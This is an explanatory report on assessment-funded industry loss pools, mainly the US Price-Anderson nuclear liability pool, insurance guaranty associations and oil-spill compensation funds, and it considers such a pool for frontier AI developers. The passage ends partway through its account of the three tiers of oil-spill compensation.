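# Assessment-Funded Industry Loss Pools and Catastrophic Liability for AI

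## What is an assessment-funded loss pool, and what is it for?

In an assessment-funded loss pool, many firms share the cost of losses that any one of them suffers or causes. Each firm pays an assessment, a compulsory charge set by a formula in law or in the pool's rules. The owners of American nuclear reactors belong to such a pool. If an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance will pay, the owners of all the other reactors owe money too. Similar pools exist for oil spills, hurricanes and the failure of insurance companies, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

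Charging firms for a rival's accident looks odd until one sees what liability law and ordinary insurance leave unpaid.

### Liability and ordinary insurance

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the injurer took too little care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays however careful it was. Some laws also place all liability for a kind of accident on one designated party, which is called channelling. Under the main treaty on tanker spills, for example, victims can claim only against the ship's registered owner, according to the IOPC Funds (2025), the intergovernmental bodies that compensate people for such spills. Liability compensates victims, and the prospect of paying gives firms a reason to be careful.

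Insurance lets a firm or household pay a small, known premium instead of bearing the risk of a large loss. Property insurance pays policyholders for damage to what they own, while liability insurance pays people the policyholder has harmed. Under most policies, the policyholder pays the first part of a loss and the insurer pays the rest, up to a fixed limit.

Insurance relies on the law of large numbers. Kunreuther (1998), in *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage*, uses the example of a $100,000 house with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is $100, but an insurer with a single policy will pay either nothing or $100,000, and the standard deviation of its loss is about $3,160. If the insurer covers 10,000 houses that burn independently of one another, the standard deviation of the average loss drops to about $32 a house, and with a million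 houses it drops to about $3. The insurer can then charge a little over $100 a house and be fairly sure of covering its claims. It also holds capital for bad years. *Compensation-based risk-sharing* (2025) gives the example of requiring premiums and capital together to cover all claims with 99.5% probability.

### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

An insurer has to estimate how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires but little on severe earthquakes in any one place, so for earthquakes they rely on scientific models and add a margin for doubt. Kunreuther reports a survey in which underwriters priced earthquake cover for a factory. When experts disagreed about both the probability and the size of the loss, the underwriters wanted on average 1.43 to 1.77 times the premium they wanted when the experts agreed. Those averages rest on only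 6 to 23 answers each, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but disagreement raised the average premium in every version of the question.

Missing data raises the price of cover but doesn't necessarily rule it out. In *Commentary*, a 2006 article on government catastrophe insurance, the economist Dwight Jaffee points out that insurers covered telecommunications satellites from the first launch. He gives more weight to the size of catastrophic losses and their tendency to occur together as obstacles to cover.

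Losses are correlated when they strike many insured parties at once because they share a cause, as when an earthquake damages thousands of houses in the same minute. Even a weak link does a lot of damage to the arithmetic. Suppose the losses on any two of the insurer's houses have a correlation of just 0.04. The standard deviation of the average loss on *n* houses is then

σ × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × 0.04),

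where σ is the $3,160 for a single house. As *n* grows, the terms in 1/*n* vanish and the result settles at a fifth of σ, or about $630 a house, against an expected loss of $100. Selling another million policies does nothing to lower it. The insurer has to hold capital against that risk every year, and investors want a return on the capital, so the premium climbs well above the expected loss.

Jaffee notes that when a single event can cause an enormous loss, an insurer that splits its exposure equally between two such risks may be in more danger than if it had kept to one. Insurers can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but Cutler and Zeckhauser warn that a big enough loss may exceed the capital of the whole reinsurance industry. Jaffee and Russell argue in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* that private catastrophe insurance fails mainly because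 insurers cannot arrange enough capital to pay for a large loss.

None of this makes a peril permanently uninsurable. The United States had active private markets for hurricane, earthquake and terrorism cover about fifteen years before Jaffee wrote, and world capital markets are large enough to absorb most disasters. Jaffee suspects that managers avoid these risks partly because they would lose their jobs if the bet went wrong. Still, cover is often missing where the potential harm is greatest, and catastrophic AI risks are among those that policies typically exclude, as Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

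### The judgment-proof problem

A firm without adequate insurance remains liable, but it can pay only what it has. Economists and lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis. An injurer with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because it loses everything either way. Victims of the larger accident are not fully compensated, and the injurer has too little reason to prevent it.

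Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, *L* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

A firm that cares only about its expected costs, and that faces strict liability, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *L*).

If the firm's assets *y* are smaller than the loss *L*, each extra dollar spent on care saves the firm less than it saves society as a whole, so the firm takes too little care. The poorer the firm, the less care it takes. It may also enter a business it should stay out of. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can never lose more than $100 million. A negligence rule reduces the problem because a firm that takes due care owes nothing, which gives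 it more reason to be careful.

Limited assets also weaken demand for insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would go towards harm it would never have paid for. In Shavell's model, a firm that is indifferent to risk and has too few assets to cover the harm buys no liability insurance. So even an insurer with ample capital might find few customers.

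Trout notes that large firms are judgment-proof too, but only when an accident is very large, and cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the effect.

Shavell considers several remedies, each with a weakness. Compulsory insurance leads firms to take proper care if insurers can observe what firms do and set premiums accordingly. If insurers cannot, a fully insured firm in the model takes no care. Minimum asset requirements exclude some firms whose activity is worth more than its expected harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) examines these requirements at more length. Safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows. Extending liability to other parties reduces risk to the extent that those parties have money at stake and can control what the injurer does.

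A loss pool that pays liability claims belongs with this last remedy. But Shavell's examples are employers and parent companies, which can give orders. The other parties in an industry pool are mostly competitors, and much of the argument over such pools is about whether competitors can influence one another's safety at all.

### Sharing losses without knowing the odds

Pools have one real advantage over insurers, which is that they can operate without knowing how likely a loss is. An insurer needs a probability because it must set its price in advance, whereas firms in a pool can wait to pay until a loss has happened. *The Diversification Theorem Restated* (Skogh and Wu, 2005) shows that parties who presume they are equal risks can all gain by sharing losses, even when nobody can say how likely a loss is.

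*Göran Skogh on Risk Sharing and Environmental Policy* (Faure and Porrini, 2017) retells their illustration. Two shipowners with similar ships, cargoes, crews and routes have no insurer, so they agree to split the loss if either ship sinks. Other owners join, and those with more valuable cargoes take larger shares. Later the members begin to pay in advance, write safety rules, and adjust the shares as they learn which ships are riskier. Real shipowners do much the same in their protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutuals, meaning insurers owned by the firms they insure.

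Voluntary pools have trouble when members differ in size and risk. Oil companies can join the pool Oil Insurance Limited for offshore accidents, but Faure and Porrini report that the largest operators find it unattractive because they expect to subsidise smaller and riskier ones. If the safest or richest firms stay out, the pool loses the members whose money it most needs. A compulsory assessment keeps them in, but they still object to the subsidy, and the formula for setting shares has to address that. Compulsion also doesn't diversify the pool's risk. If one event damages every member, each has to pay for the others just when it is short of money itself.

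### The parts of a pool, with an example

A pre-funded pool collects money before any loss, so that cash is ready when claims arrive, while a post-funded pool collects only after a loss. Mixed pools build up a fund and can charge members more if it runs low. American reactor owners are subject to retrospective premiums, which are assessments that fall due only if a loss occurs. The law fixes the formula and cap for these premiums in advance, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the cap at about $158 million per reactor.

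Each member's share depends on an assessment base, such as the number of its reactors, the tonnes of oil it receives or its revenue. The trigger is the condition that must be met before the pool pays. The responsible firm or its insurer usually pays the first part of the loss, called the retention. A cap limits what each member owes. If the money still falls short, the pool may pro-rate claims, paying the same fraction of each valid claim, or a government may have promised a backstop, which is public money for losses above what the private layers can bear. Members or the government may later recover what they paid from customers or policyholders (recoupment).

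Suppose six firms make up an industry, and one of them causes $8 billion of harm. Its assets and insurance come to $3 billion, so victims receive 37.5 cents per dollar of harm and $5 billion goes unpaid. If the six firms belong to a post-funded pool that pays once the responsible firm has exhausted its $3 billion, the other five owe $1 billion each and the victims recover everything. If the law caps each assessment at $600 million, the five contribute $3 billion in total, which gives the victims $6 billion to share, or 75 cents per dollar.

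If the accident has a 1% chance each year, the expected harm is $80 million a year. On its own, the firm bears only $30 million of that, including the part its insurer covers and recovers through premiums.

| | Victims receive, per dollar | Expected yearly cost to the responsible firm | To the other five together | To victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 37.5 cents | $30 million | $0 | $50 million |
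| Pool, $1 billion each | 100 cents | $30 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Pool, capped at $600 million each | 75 cents | $30 million | $30 million | $20 million |

The responsible firm's cost is the same in every row, so a pool of this design compensates victims but gives the firm that runs the risk no new reason of its own to be careful. Its competitors, however, now have $50 million a year at stake. A safety measure that costs $25 million a year and halves the chance of the accident would prevent $40 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. But it would save the firm only $15 million, so the firm will refuse it. The other five firms would save $25 million between them, so they would gain by insisting on the measure, or even by contributing the missing $10 million, provided they can see what the firm is doing and agree among themselves.

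If the retention were $1 billion, so that the pool paid only for losses above that amount, the firm's own expected cost would fall to $10 million a year. That would encourage moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others will bear part of the loss.

### The main pools in existence

Some pools, including the nuclear and oil-spill pools, pay liability claims from people injured by a member of the industry or its product. The Fuels Industry Association of South Africa describes the oil fund as compensation for victims who do not recover in full from the shipowner. The IOPC Funds (2025) charge anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil a year in a member state.

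Other pools mainly cover damage to policyholders' own property. Jaffee describes two, Florida's hurricane fund and the federal terrorism programme, which support insurers after such losses. The insurers did not cause the hurricane or the attack, so charging them more does little to reduce future losses unless higher premiums lead owners to build more safely.

Guaranty associations are American state bodies that pay the claims of failed insurers by assessing the surviving ones. Friedman (2025) notes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that they step in only once a member has become insolvent. It does not matter whether the insurer failed because of a surge of claims after a storm or because of bad management.

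| Pool | Pays for | Peril | Payers | Timing | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear pool | Liability | Reactor accidents | Owners of large reactors | After the loss | Damage exceeds the plant's own insurance |
| IOPC Funds | Liability | Oil spills from tankers | Large receivers of oil | Mostly after | Shipowner's payment leaves victims short |
| California Wildfire Fund | Liability | Fires started by power equipment | Large electric utilities and their customers | Mostly before | Claims exceed the utility's retention |
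| US vaccine injury programme | Injury claims, in place of most lawsuits | Harm from routine vaccines | Vaccine makers, through a tax on doses | Before | An accepted injury claim |
| Florida hurricane fund | Property | Hurricanes | Insurers, then policyholders | Mixed | An insurer's losses exceed its retention |
| US terrorism programme | Mainly property | Terrorist attacks | The Treasury, then policyholders | After | A certified attack with losses above a set level |
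| State guaranty associations | Insolvency | Failure of an insurer | Surviving insurers | Mostly after | A member becomes insolvent |

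## How does the pool behind US nuclear plants work?

The US reactor owners' pool operates under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has amended many times since. People who propose loss pools for AI cite it more often than any other model. The Act makes the owners share losses and caps what the industry as a whole can owe. For its first 18 years, the Act had no pool, and the federal government covered the losses that the other owners would cover now.

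### From federal indemnity to industry assessments

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but the companies could not buy enough insurance for a serious accident. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes the arrangement that followed. Insurers could offer $60 million of cover. The government added an indemnity, a promise to pay up to $500 million of a plant's liabilities above that. Congress then capped liability for any one accident at their total, $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars.

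Victims gained a source of money far larger than any insurance policy, and companies knew the most they could lose. Electric utilities and equipment makers told Congress, then and at later renewals, that they would probably stay out of nuclear power without a limit on their liability. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but insurance was in fact in short supply.

The government began to withdraw its indemnity in 1965, when Congress provided that each extra dollar of private insurance would reduce it by a dollar. In 1975 Congress went much further and made the owners of large reactors insure one another. If an accident cost more than the plant's own insurance covered, each owner would pay up to $5 million per reactor. Senator Tunney argued at the time that the indemnity had been meant to give a young industry time to build a safety record and grow rich enough to carry its own risks.

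Each new reactor added $5 million to the industry's share and reduced the government's by the same amount. In November 1982, the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty assessments of $5 million came to $400 million, which, with $160 million of insurance, reached the $560 million cap and reduced the federal indemnity for large reactors to zero.

Inflation had eroded most of the value of the government's promise by the time the industry replaced it. Congress had left the cap at $560 million for 25 years, and by 1982 it was worth about $1.5 billion in 2019 money, less than a third of its original value. The large increase came in 1988, when Congress raised the maximum assessment from $5 million to $63 million and told the NRC to adjust it for inflation at least every five years. The maximum has roughly kept pace with prices since.

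| Year | Insurance | Maximum assessment per reactor | Federal indemnity for large reactors | Total for one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | None | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $63 million | None | $7.3 billion |
| 2020 | $450 million | $131.1 million | None | $13.4 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $158.0 million | None | $16.3 billion |

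The totals for 2020 and 2025 include a 5% surcharge, which owners would pay only if the rest ran out.

The NRC's authority to bring new reactors under the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, although reactors already covered stay covered. In 2021 the NRC recommended renewing it for only ten years, so that Congress could review the Act again once it knew more about new reactor designs and the retirement of old plants. Congress instead extended it by forty years, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). Congress can amend the Act at any time, but it made its biggest changes to the sums in 1975, 1988 and 2005, when it was also renewing the law, and the next renewal is not due until 2065.

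### The layers today

The owner of each plant must buy as much liability insurance as the market will sell, which is currently $500 million per site, regardless of the number of reactors. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurers and reinsurers that share the risk because there are too few reactors for any one company to rely on the law of large numbers. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family whose house becomes uninhabitable after one cannot claim on its home insurance.

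If claims exceed $500 million, the second layer begins. The owners of all reactors with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts divide the excess equally, up to about $158.0 million per reactor for each accident. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same assessment as everyone else. The owners keep their money until an accident happens, although officials sometimes describe this layer as a fund containing about $15 billion.

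If both layers together fall short, each owner owes a surcharge of up to 5% of the maximum assessment, or about $7.9 million per reactor. With the surcharge, an owner can owe up to $165.9 million per reactor for one accident.

The total coverage depends on how many reactors are counted. In 2025 the NRC counted 95, which included the 94 in operation and San Onofre 1 in California, which no longer runs but still belongs to the pool. With 95 reactors, the two layers provide $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with the surcharge. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives the same amount per reactor but counts only the 94 in operation, for a total of $15.35 billion, or about $16.1 billion with the surcharge. The last inflation adjustment was in 2023, so the next is due by 2028.

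The pool loses $158 million of cover each time a reactor leaves it. When a plant closes for good, the NRC normally lets its owner drop out of the second layer and carry only $100 million of insurance, because it considers a reactor without fuel much less dangerous. The number of US reactors has fallen since 1996, when there were 110, but the decline has stopped for now. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports plans to restart three closed reactors, in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa.

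Small reactors may not add much to the pool. Since 2005, several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts on one site have counted as a single reactor if their combined capacity does not exceed 1,300 megawatts. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, the owner of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, compared with $995.6 million for six large reactors.

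The owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts owes no assessment. For power reactors of this size, the NRC sets the required insurance by a formula based on capacity and nearby population, up to $74 million. The federal government covers the rest, up to a total of $560 million, the same arrangement and limit as in 1957. X-energy's planned 80-megawatt reactors in Texas would be exempt from the assessment, while TerraPower would owe as much for its 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming as the owner of a plant three times its size. The R Street Institute, a think tank, suggested in 2019 that small reactors with safer designs should have their own liability pool, with lower charges.

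### A $5 billion accident

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $5 billion of damage to the public. American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500 million. The other $4.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, comes to about $47.4 million each.

The owners would pay this over two years, because the Act limits each year's payment to about $24.7 million per reactor so that they don't have to find all the cash at once. They would pay $24.7 million per reactor in the first year and $22.7 million in the second. The first instalment would raise about $2.3 billion across the industry, so nearly half the victims' money would arrive a year later unless somebody advanced it.

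| Damage to the public | Assessment per reactor | Yearly instalments | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5.3 million | 1 | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $47.4 million | 2 | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 5 | Nothing |
| $15.5 billion | $158.0 million | 7 | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $165.9 million | 7 | $13.7 billion |

A full assessment takes seven years because six payments of $24.7 million make only $148.2 million, leaving $9.8 million for the seventh.

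In the $5 billion case, the owner of the failed reactor pays about 1% of the damage in assessments. For harm to the public, it pays no more per reactor than any other owner in the pool. It also loses the reactor and has to clean up the site, and the NRC requires every owner to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate property insurance for that cleanup.

Under the Act, the NRC may accept a smaller instalment if the full amount would cause undue hardship to an owner of several reactors, or if more than one accident happens in a year. It must then collect the difference later with interest. The NRC also guarantees the payment if an owner defaults, so federal money still backs the scheme, although the government no longer promises to pay directly for accidents at large reactors.

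### Could the owners pay?

A guarantee of that kind is cheap only if the owners are good for the money. The NRC has tested this five times, using a method devised in 1976 by Ronald Melicher, a professor at the University of Colorado. He took the accounts of four utilities, subtracted a hypothetical assessment for each reactor, and looked at what happened to earnings per share, return on shareholders' equity and interest coverage. The last of these compares a company's income with its interest bill:

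(net income + interest) ÷ interest.

Later versions of the test treated a result below 2 as a sign of hardship.

| Test | Companies | Finding, for a yearly assessment per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 4 | $3 million and $5 million cause no undue stress |
| 1979 | 4 | $10 million is manageable, $20 million marginal |
| 1983 | 4 | $20 million has significant effects, $50 million causes difficulties |
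| 1998 | 4 | All four can afford somewhere between $20 million and $50 million |
| 2020 | 8 | Seven of eight can afford somewhere between $20 million and $50 million |

The present limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of the range that owners can apparently afford, but some members were weaker than the average. Exelon, whose shares in reactors added up to 17.35, had interest coverage of 2.36 on its 2018 accounts. An assessment of $20 million per reactor would have cut that to 2.15, and one of $50 million to 1.83. FirstEnergy's generating subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2018, and Arceneaux and colleagues concluded that the parent company's cash flow could not support even $5 million per reactor. Pacific Gas and Electric, facing wildfire claims, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Two of the eight companies in the sample were therefore in serious trouble for reasons unrelated to a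 nuclear accident.

The test also covers only one year at a time, while a full assessment is spread over seven. A company that can come up with $25 million per reactor in one year may not be able to do so for seven years in a row. The test also uses accounts from ordinary years, but after a severe accident regulators might shut down similar reactors, cutting owners' income just when they owed assessments.

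Owners would find it even harder to pay for several accidents at once. The Congressional Research Service estimates that simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, would count as three incidents and raise the industry's cap to $47.8 billion. The yearly limit applies to each incident separately, so an owner could owe about $74 million a year for each of its reactors. That is well above the $50 million that the 2020 test found small companies, and companies with many reactors, might be unable to pay. The NRC could spread the payments over a longer period, but victims would then wait even longer for compensation.

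### Who is liable, and what victims have to prove

A reactor accident might be caused by the reactor's owner, designer, builders, parts suppliers or maintenance contractors. The Act channels the cost to the reactor's licensed operator. Unlike the treaty on tanker spills, it lets victims sue other companies, such as suppliers, and a court may find those companies liable, but the operator's insurance and the industry's assessments pay the damages. Lawyers call this economic channelling, to distinguish it from the legal channelling in the main international nuclear treaties.

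Suppliers therefore benefit from the pool without owing assessments for American accidents. Congress has decided that suppliers should help pay for some accidents abroad, but the Department of Energy has not yet settled the formula. Victims benefit because they don't have to work out which company was at fault before they can find one able to pay. After the accident at Three Mile Island, for instance, the same cover protected the plant's owners, its engineers and the companies that had sold it equipment.

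Victims may still have to prove that somebody was at fault, unless the NRC determines that the accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Congress created this category in 1966 because many states had no strict liability rule for nuclear accidents. To qualify, an accident must release substantial radioactive material or radiation beyond the site, and must have caused, or be likely to cause, substantial damage to people or property there.

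Once the NRC has made that finding, the defendants can no longer argue that they took proper care, that the victim was careless, or that a government body or charity is immune from suit. They also cannot object that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Congress at first required that discovery to come within ten years of the accident, extended the limit to twenty years in 1975 and removed it in 1988, which matters for cancers that take decades to appear. The victim must still prove the injury or damage, the amount of the loss and the link to the radioactive release.

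This rule doesn't cover less serious accidents, and the law on those has become less settled. Sisters in Missouri sued over exposure to radioactive material stored near them, and the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, allowed them to rely on state standards of care. The defendants could therefore be liable even if they had obeyed every federal safety rule. Three other appeals courts have held that complying with the federal rules protects a company. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined in May 2026 to resolve the conflict, so the same conduct can lead to liability in one state and not in another.

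The Act covers injury, illness, death, property damage and the living expenses of people who have to leave their homes. Since 1988 it has also covered precautionary evacuations, even if no radiation escapes. It excludes acts of war, employees' compensation claims and damage to the plant itself.

### Three Mile Island

The largest test of these arrangements came on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not spend. Some did, returning several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also reimbursed lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action for economic losses. The last lawsuit over the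 accident ended in 2003.

The insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claims and $29 million, or about 40%, to expenses. The NRC says $140 million of insurance was available at the time, while Arceneaux and colleagues say the requirement for 1979 was $160 million. Either amount was well above the total paid, so the first layer covered it all and the other reactor owners paid nothing.

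Between 1957 and 2018, American Nuclear Insurers received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses. No single accident has ever exhausted the first layer of insurance, so nobody has yet had to collect a retrospective premium, spread one over seven years or cover a default. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that nuclear insurers can get cash to evacuees quickly, but little evidence of how well the pool would work. The accident also cost the public much less than it cost the plant, whose reactor took about twelve years and $973 million to clean up.

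### When the money runs out

Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of what the worst accidents at American plants might cost the surrounding area, drawn from the risk studies that owners submit when they renew their licences. The estimates ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The pool could cover the lowest estimate in full, but less than a third of the highest.

If a federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, it takes control of the money. The insurers and the NRC can then pay out no more than 15% of the total, currently about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. Before allowing more, the court must normally approve a plan that sets priorities among different kinds of claim and reserves money for people whose illnesses have not yet appeared, because the first people to sue could otherwise use up the pool.

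Meanwhile the NRC surveys the causes and extent of the damage and reports to Congress. The President sends Congress an estimate of the total, proposals for raising more money and a plan for "full and prompt compensation for all valid claims". Congress must then consider the matter under special procedures in the Act.

Congress does not have to cover the shortfall. In 1975 it committed itself to review any such accident and take whatever action it thought necessary, and in 1988 it made full compensation the stated goal. But the Act does not specify a source for the extra money. A future Congress could tax the nuclear industry, use general revenue, or vote for less than the victims are owed. This is weaker than a usual backstop because victims have no right to the money until Congress approves it.

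### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say that the cap lets the industry avoid part of the cost of its accidents, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Defenders point out that the cap has cost the government very little. Senator McClure told the Senate in 1985 that the government had never paid "1 dime" in public liability claims, and the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* still says the Act benefits the public "at minimal cost to the taxpayer".

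The cap on liability benefits plant owners even if no accident ever exceeds it, just as forty years of free fire insurance would benefit a company that never had a fire. Without the cap, owners would have to insure against more damage, so the size of the benefit depends on how likely a very large accident is.

A rough calculation shows how much the subsidy depends on the odds of a severe accident. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of core damage at 0.05 over ten years. If that covers the whole American fleet, it is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. Few such accidents would be disasters for the public, as Three Mile Island showed. If one in ten caused $56.8 billion of damage, the highest figure in the owners' studies, about $40.5 billion per disaster would lie above the liability cap, and the expected unpaid damage would be around $215,000 per reactor per year. It would be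 about $21,500 if one in a hundred did, and about $2.2 million if every one did. For comparison, the insurance on a single-reactor site costs about $1.1 million a year. These results are not estimates of the true subsidy, but they show that reasonable people can disagree about it a hundredfold when they disagree only about the odds of a rare event.

Even an estimate that used the right odds would overstate what victims lose from the cap, because they would not recover all their losses without the Act either. Most reactor owners could not pay for a loss of this size. Of the seven investor-owned companies in the 2020 test, only Duke Energy and Exelon had more than $16 billion in shareholders' equity on their books. Book equity is only a rough guide to what a company could pay, but it suggests that the pool offers victims more than they could get by suing most owners into bankruptcy.

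Without the cap, a company that caused a $30 billion accident could lose everything it had. The cap limits what the company owes the public to at most $165.9 million in assessments for each reactor it owns, including the one that failed. Arceneaux and colleagues concede that owners have little financial reason to work harder at preventing very large releases than smaller ones, since they may owe the same amount either way.

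The best argument for a limit came from American Nuclear Insurers. Its witness at a 2002 Senate hearing, a Mr Quattrochi, thought very few utilities would agree to a system that made a utility in New York responsible for an accident in California if there were no ceiling on the bill. Without the limit, the utilities' promise to pay for one another's accidents would collapse, and so would the second layer.

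That is a good reason to limit what the New York utility owes for another company's accident, but it doesn't show that the California utility should have the same limit for its own. Congress could keep the $158 million ceiling for the other owners and hold the one that had the accident liable for the remaining damage, up to the value of its assets.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists Germany, Japan and Switzerland among the countries that make a nuclear operator's liability unlimited. But operators must have insurance or other security for only €2.5 billion for a German nuclear power plant, ¥120 billion for a large Japanese reactor and €1.2 billion for a Swiss plant. Beyond that, victims depend on the operator's other assets or on public funds. The US system guarantees far more private money than any of these, but it also limits the losses of the owner at fault much more firmly.

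## Who is made to pay?

American law charges the cost of a reactor accident to reactor operators, which create the danger and know most about reducing it. For other risks, legislators have chosen different payers. Companies that receive oil by sea pay part of the cost of a tanker spill because they profit from the trade. When an insurer fails, its surviving competitors pay, although they played no part in the failure. California's wildfire fund takes money from both utility shareholders and customers. A company that the law requires to pay may also recover the money from someone else, so it does not always bear the cost.

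### Surviving insurers and their customers

Every US state has a guaranty association. The *Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2009) is a template for the state laws that govern these associations, written by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate. Insurers must join as a condition of their licence. A member that doesn't pay an assessment can lose its licence or be fined up to 5% of the unpaid amount for each month it is late.

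The association steps in only after a court in the insurer's home state finds the insurer insolvent and issues a final order to liquidate it. The association then takes over the unpaid claims, including those that arise in the 30 days after the order, while policyholders look for another insurer. Under the model act, it pays workers' compensation claims in full, up to $500,000 per claimant on most other claims, and up to $10,000 per policy for premiums paid in advance. States set their own limits. Florida's general limit is $300,000, with another $200,000 for damage to a house and its contents. States may also exclude policyholders worth more than $50 million, presumably because they can bear the loss themselves.

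The association charges members in proportion to the premiums they collected in the state the year before, up to 2% of those premiums a year. In a state where members collect $10 billion, it can raise at most $200 million a year. If claims exceed that, the association pays the same share of each claim, then pays the rest as more money comes in. It can postpone the charge for an insurer that would otherwise fall below its minimum capital, so that one failure doesn't cause another. The other members cover the difference in the meantime, and the insurer cannot pay dividends until the postponement ends.

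Insurers rarely bear the whole charge. NCIGF's *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* (2025), from the associations' national body, lists three ways to recoup it. Some states let insurers add a separate surcharge to each policy, and others let them include the cost in their ordinary prices. In about 20 states, insurers can deduct assessments from the premium tax they owe the state, commonly 20% of the assessment each year. An insurer that pays $1 million and deducts $200,000 in each of the next five years gets all of it back, but without interest. At an interest rate of 5%, those deductions are worth about $866,000 at the time of the payment, so the state's taxpayers bear some 87% of the cost and the insurer 13%.

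Florida has recently had to use these powers on a large scale. Seven property insurers failed there in 2022 and 2023, leaving 47,596 claims and $1.67 billion in losses, according to the Florida Insurance Guaranty Association's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The largest, United Property & Casualty, had 15,140 open claims in the state when a court ordered its liquidation in February 2023. By the end of 2025, the number of claims had grown 65%, to 25,019.

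The association had already charged 0.7% of premiums in 2021 for earlier insurer failures. In 2022 it charged 2%, the most the law allowed for an ordinary assessment. In 2023 it added a 1% emergency assessment, which Florida permits only when hurricane losses have caused an insolvency, and borrowed $600 million against the proceeds to pay claims at once. Assessments brought in $1.69 billion between 2021 and 2025, or 63% of its money. Another 34% came from the remaining assets of failed insurers.

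Before 2015, Florida's insurers paid assessments from their own funds and then recovered the money from customers. The law now also lets them hand the money over as customers pay it. An insurer that does this neither advances nor loses any money, so it is in effect collecting a tax on policyholders. Since 2022, insurers have been free to absorb the charge instead of passing it on.

The 1% charge cost each household little, about $31 a year on an average home premium of $3,066 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Florida's governor proposed suspending it in 2024, but the state dropped the idea because the association owed the money to bondholders. The charge ended on 1 October 2026, two years early, after a quiet hurricane season and no new insurer failures.

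Customers who chose a sound insurer pay for those who did not, and the best justification is that they would have the same protection if their own insurer failed. Florida also limits the subsidy by keeping car insurance in a separate account, so drivers did not pay for the failed home insurers. The model act offers states a similar option. Charging a narrower group is easier to justify but can raise less money, and the act's drafters warn that each account needs enough premiums behind it to cover the likely failures.

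### Shipowners and oil receivers

After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in the English Channel in 1967, governments had to decide who should pay for such spills. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Review of the International Compensation Regime* (2003) recounts the dispute over who was the "polluter". One side blamed the oil companies, because oil did the damage and the companies made large profits and chose the ships. The other blamed the shipowners, who had taken charge of the cargo, although freight made up only 8% of the pump price of petrol. Treaty conferences in 1969 and 1971 split the cost between the two industries.

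The clubs, which insure the shipowners, wrote the paper to oppose a proposal from the oil companies that would have moved more of the cost onto ships. Their account of the bargain is still useful because it explains why the treaties do not assign liability by fault. The registered owner is liable, even if another company ran the ship badly, because victims can easily identify the owner. The owner can pursue that company after the victims have been paid.

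Compensation then comes in three tiers. The shipowner pays first, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship. After an increase in 2003, the limits ran from under 5 million to about 90 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. If that is not enough, or a small tanker's owner has no insurance, the 1992 Fund pays, which covers 123 states. A Supplementary Fund provides the third tier for 34 of those states and has never had a claim. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the total available at up to $1 billion.

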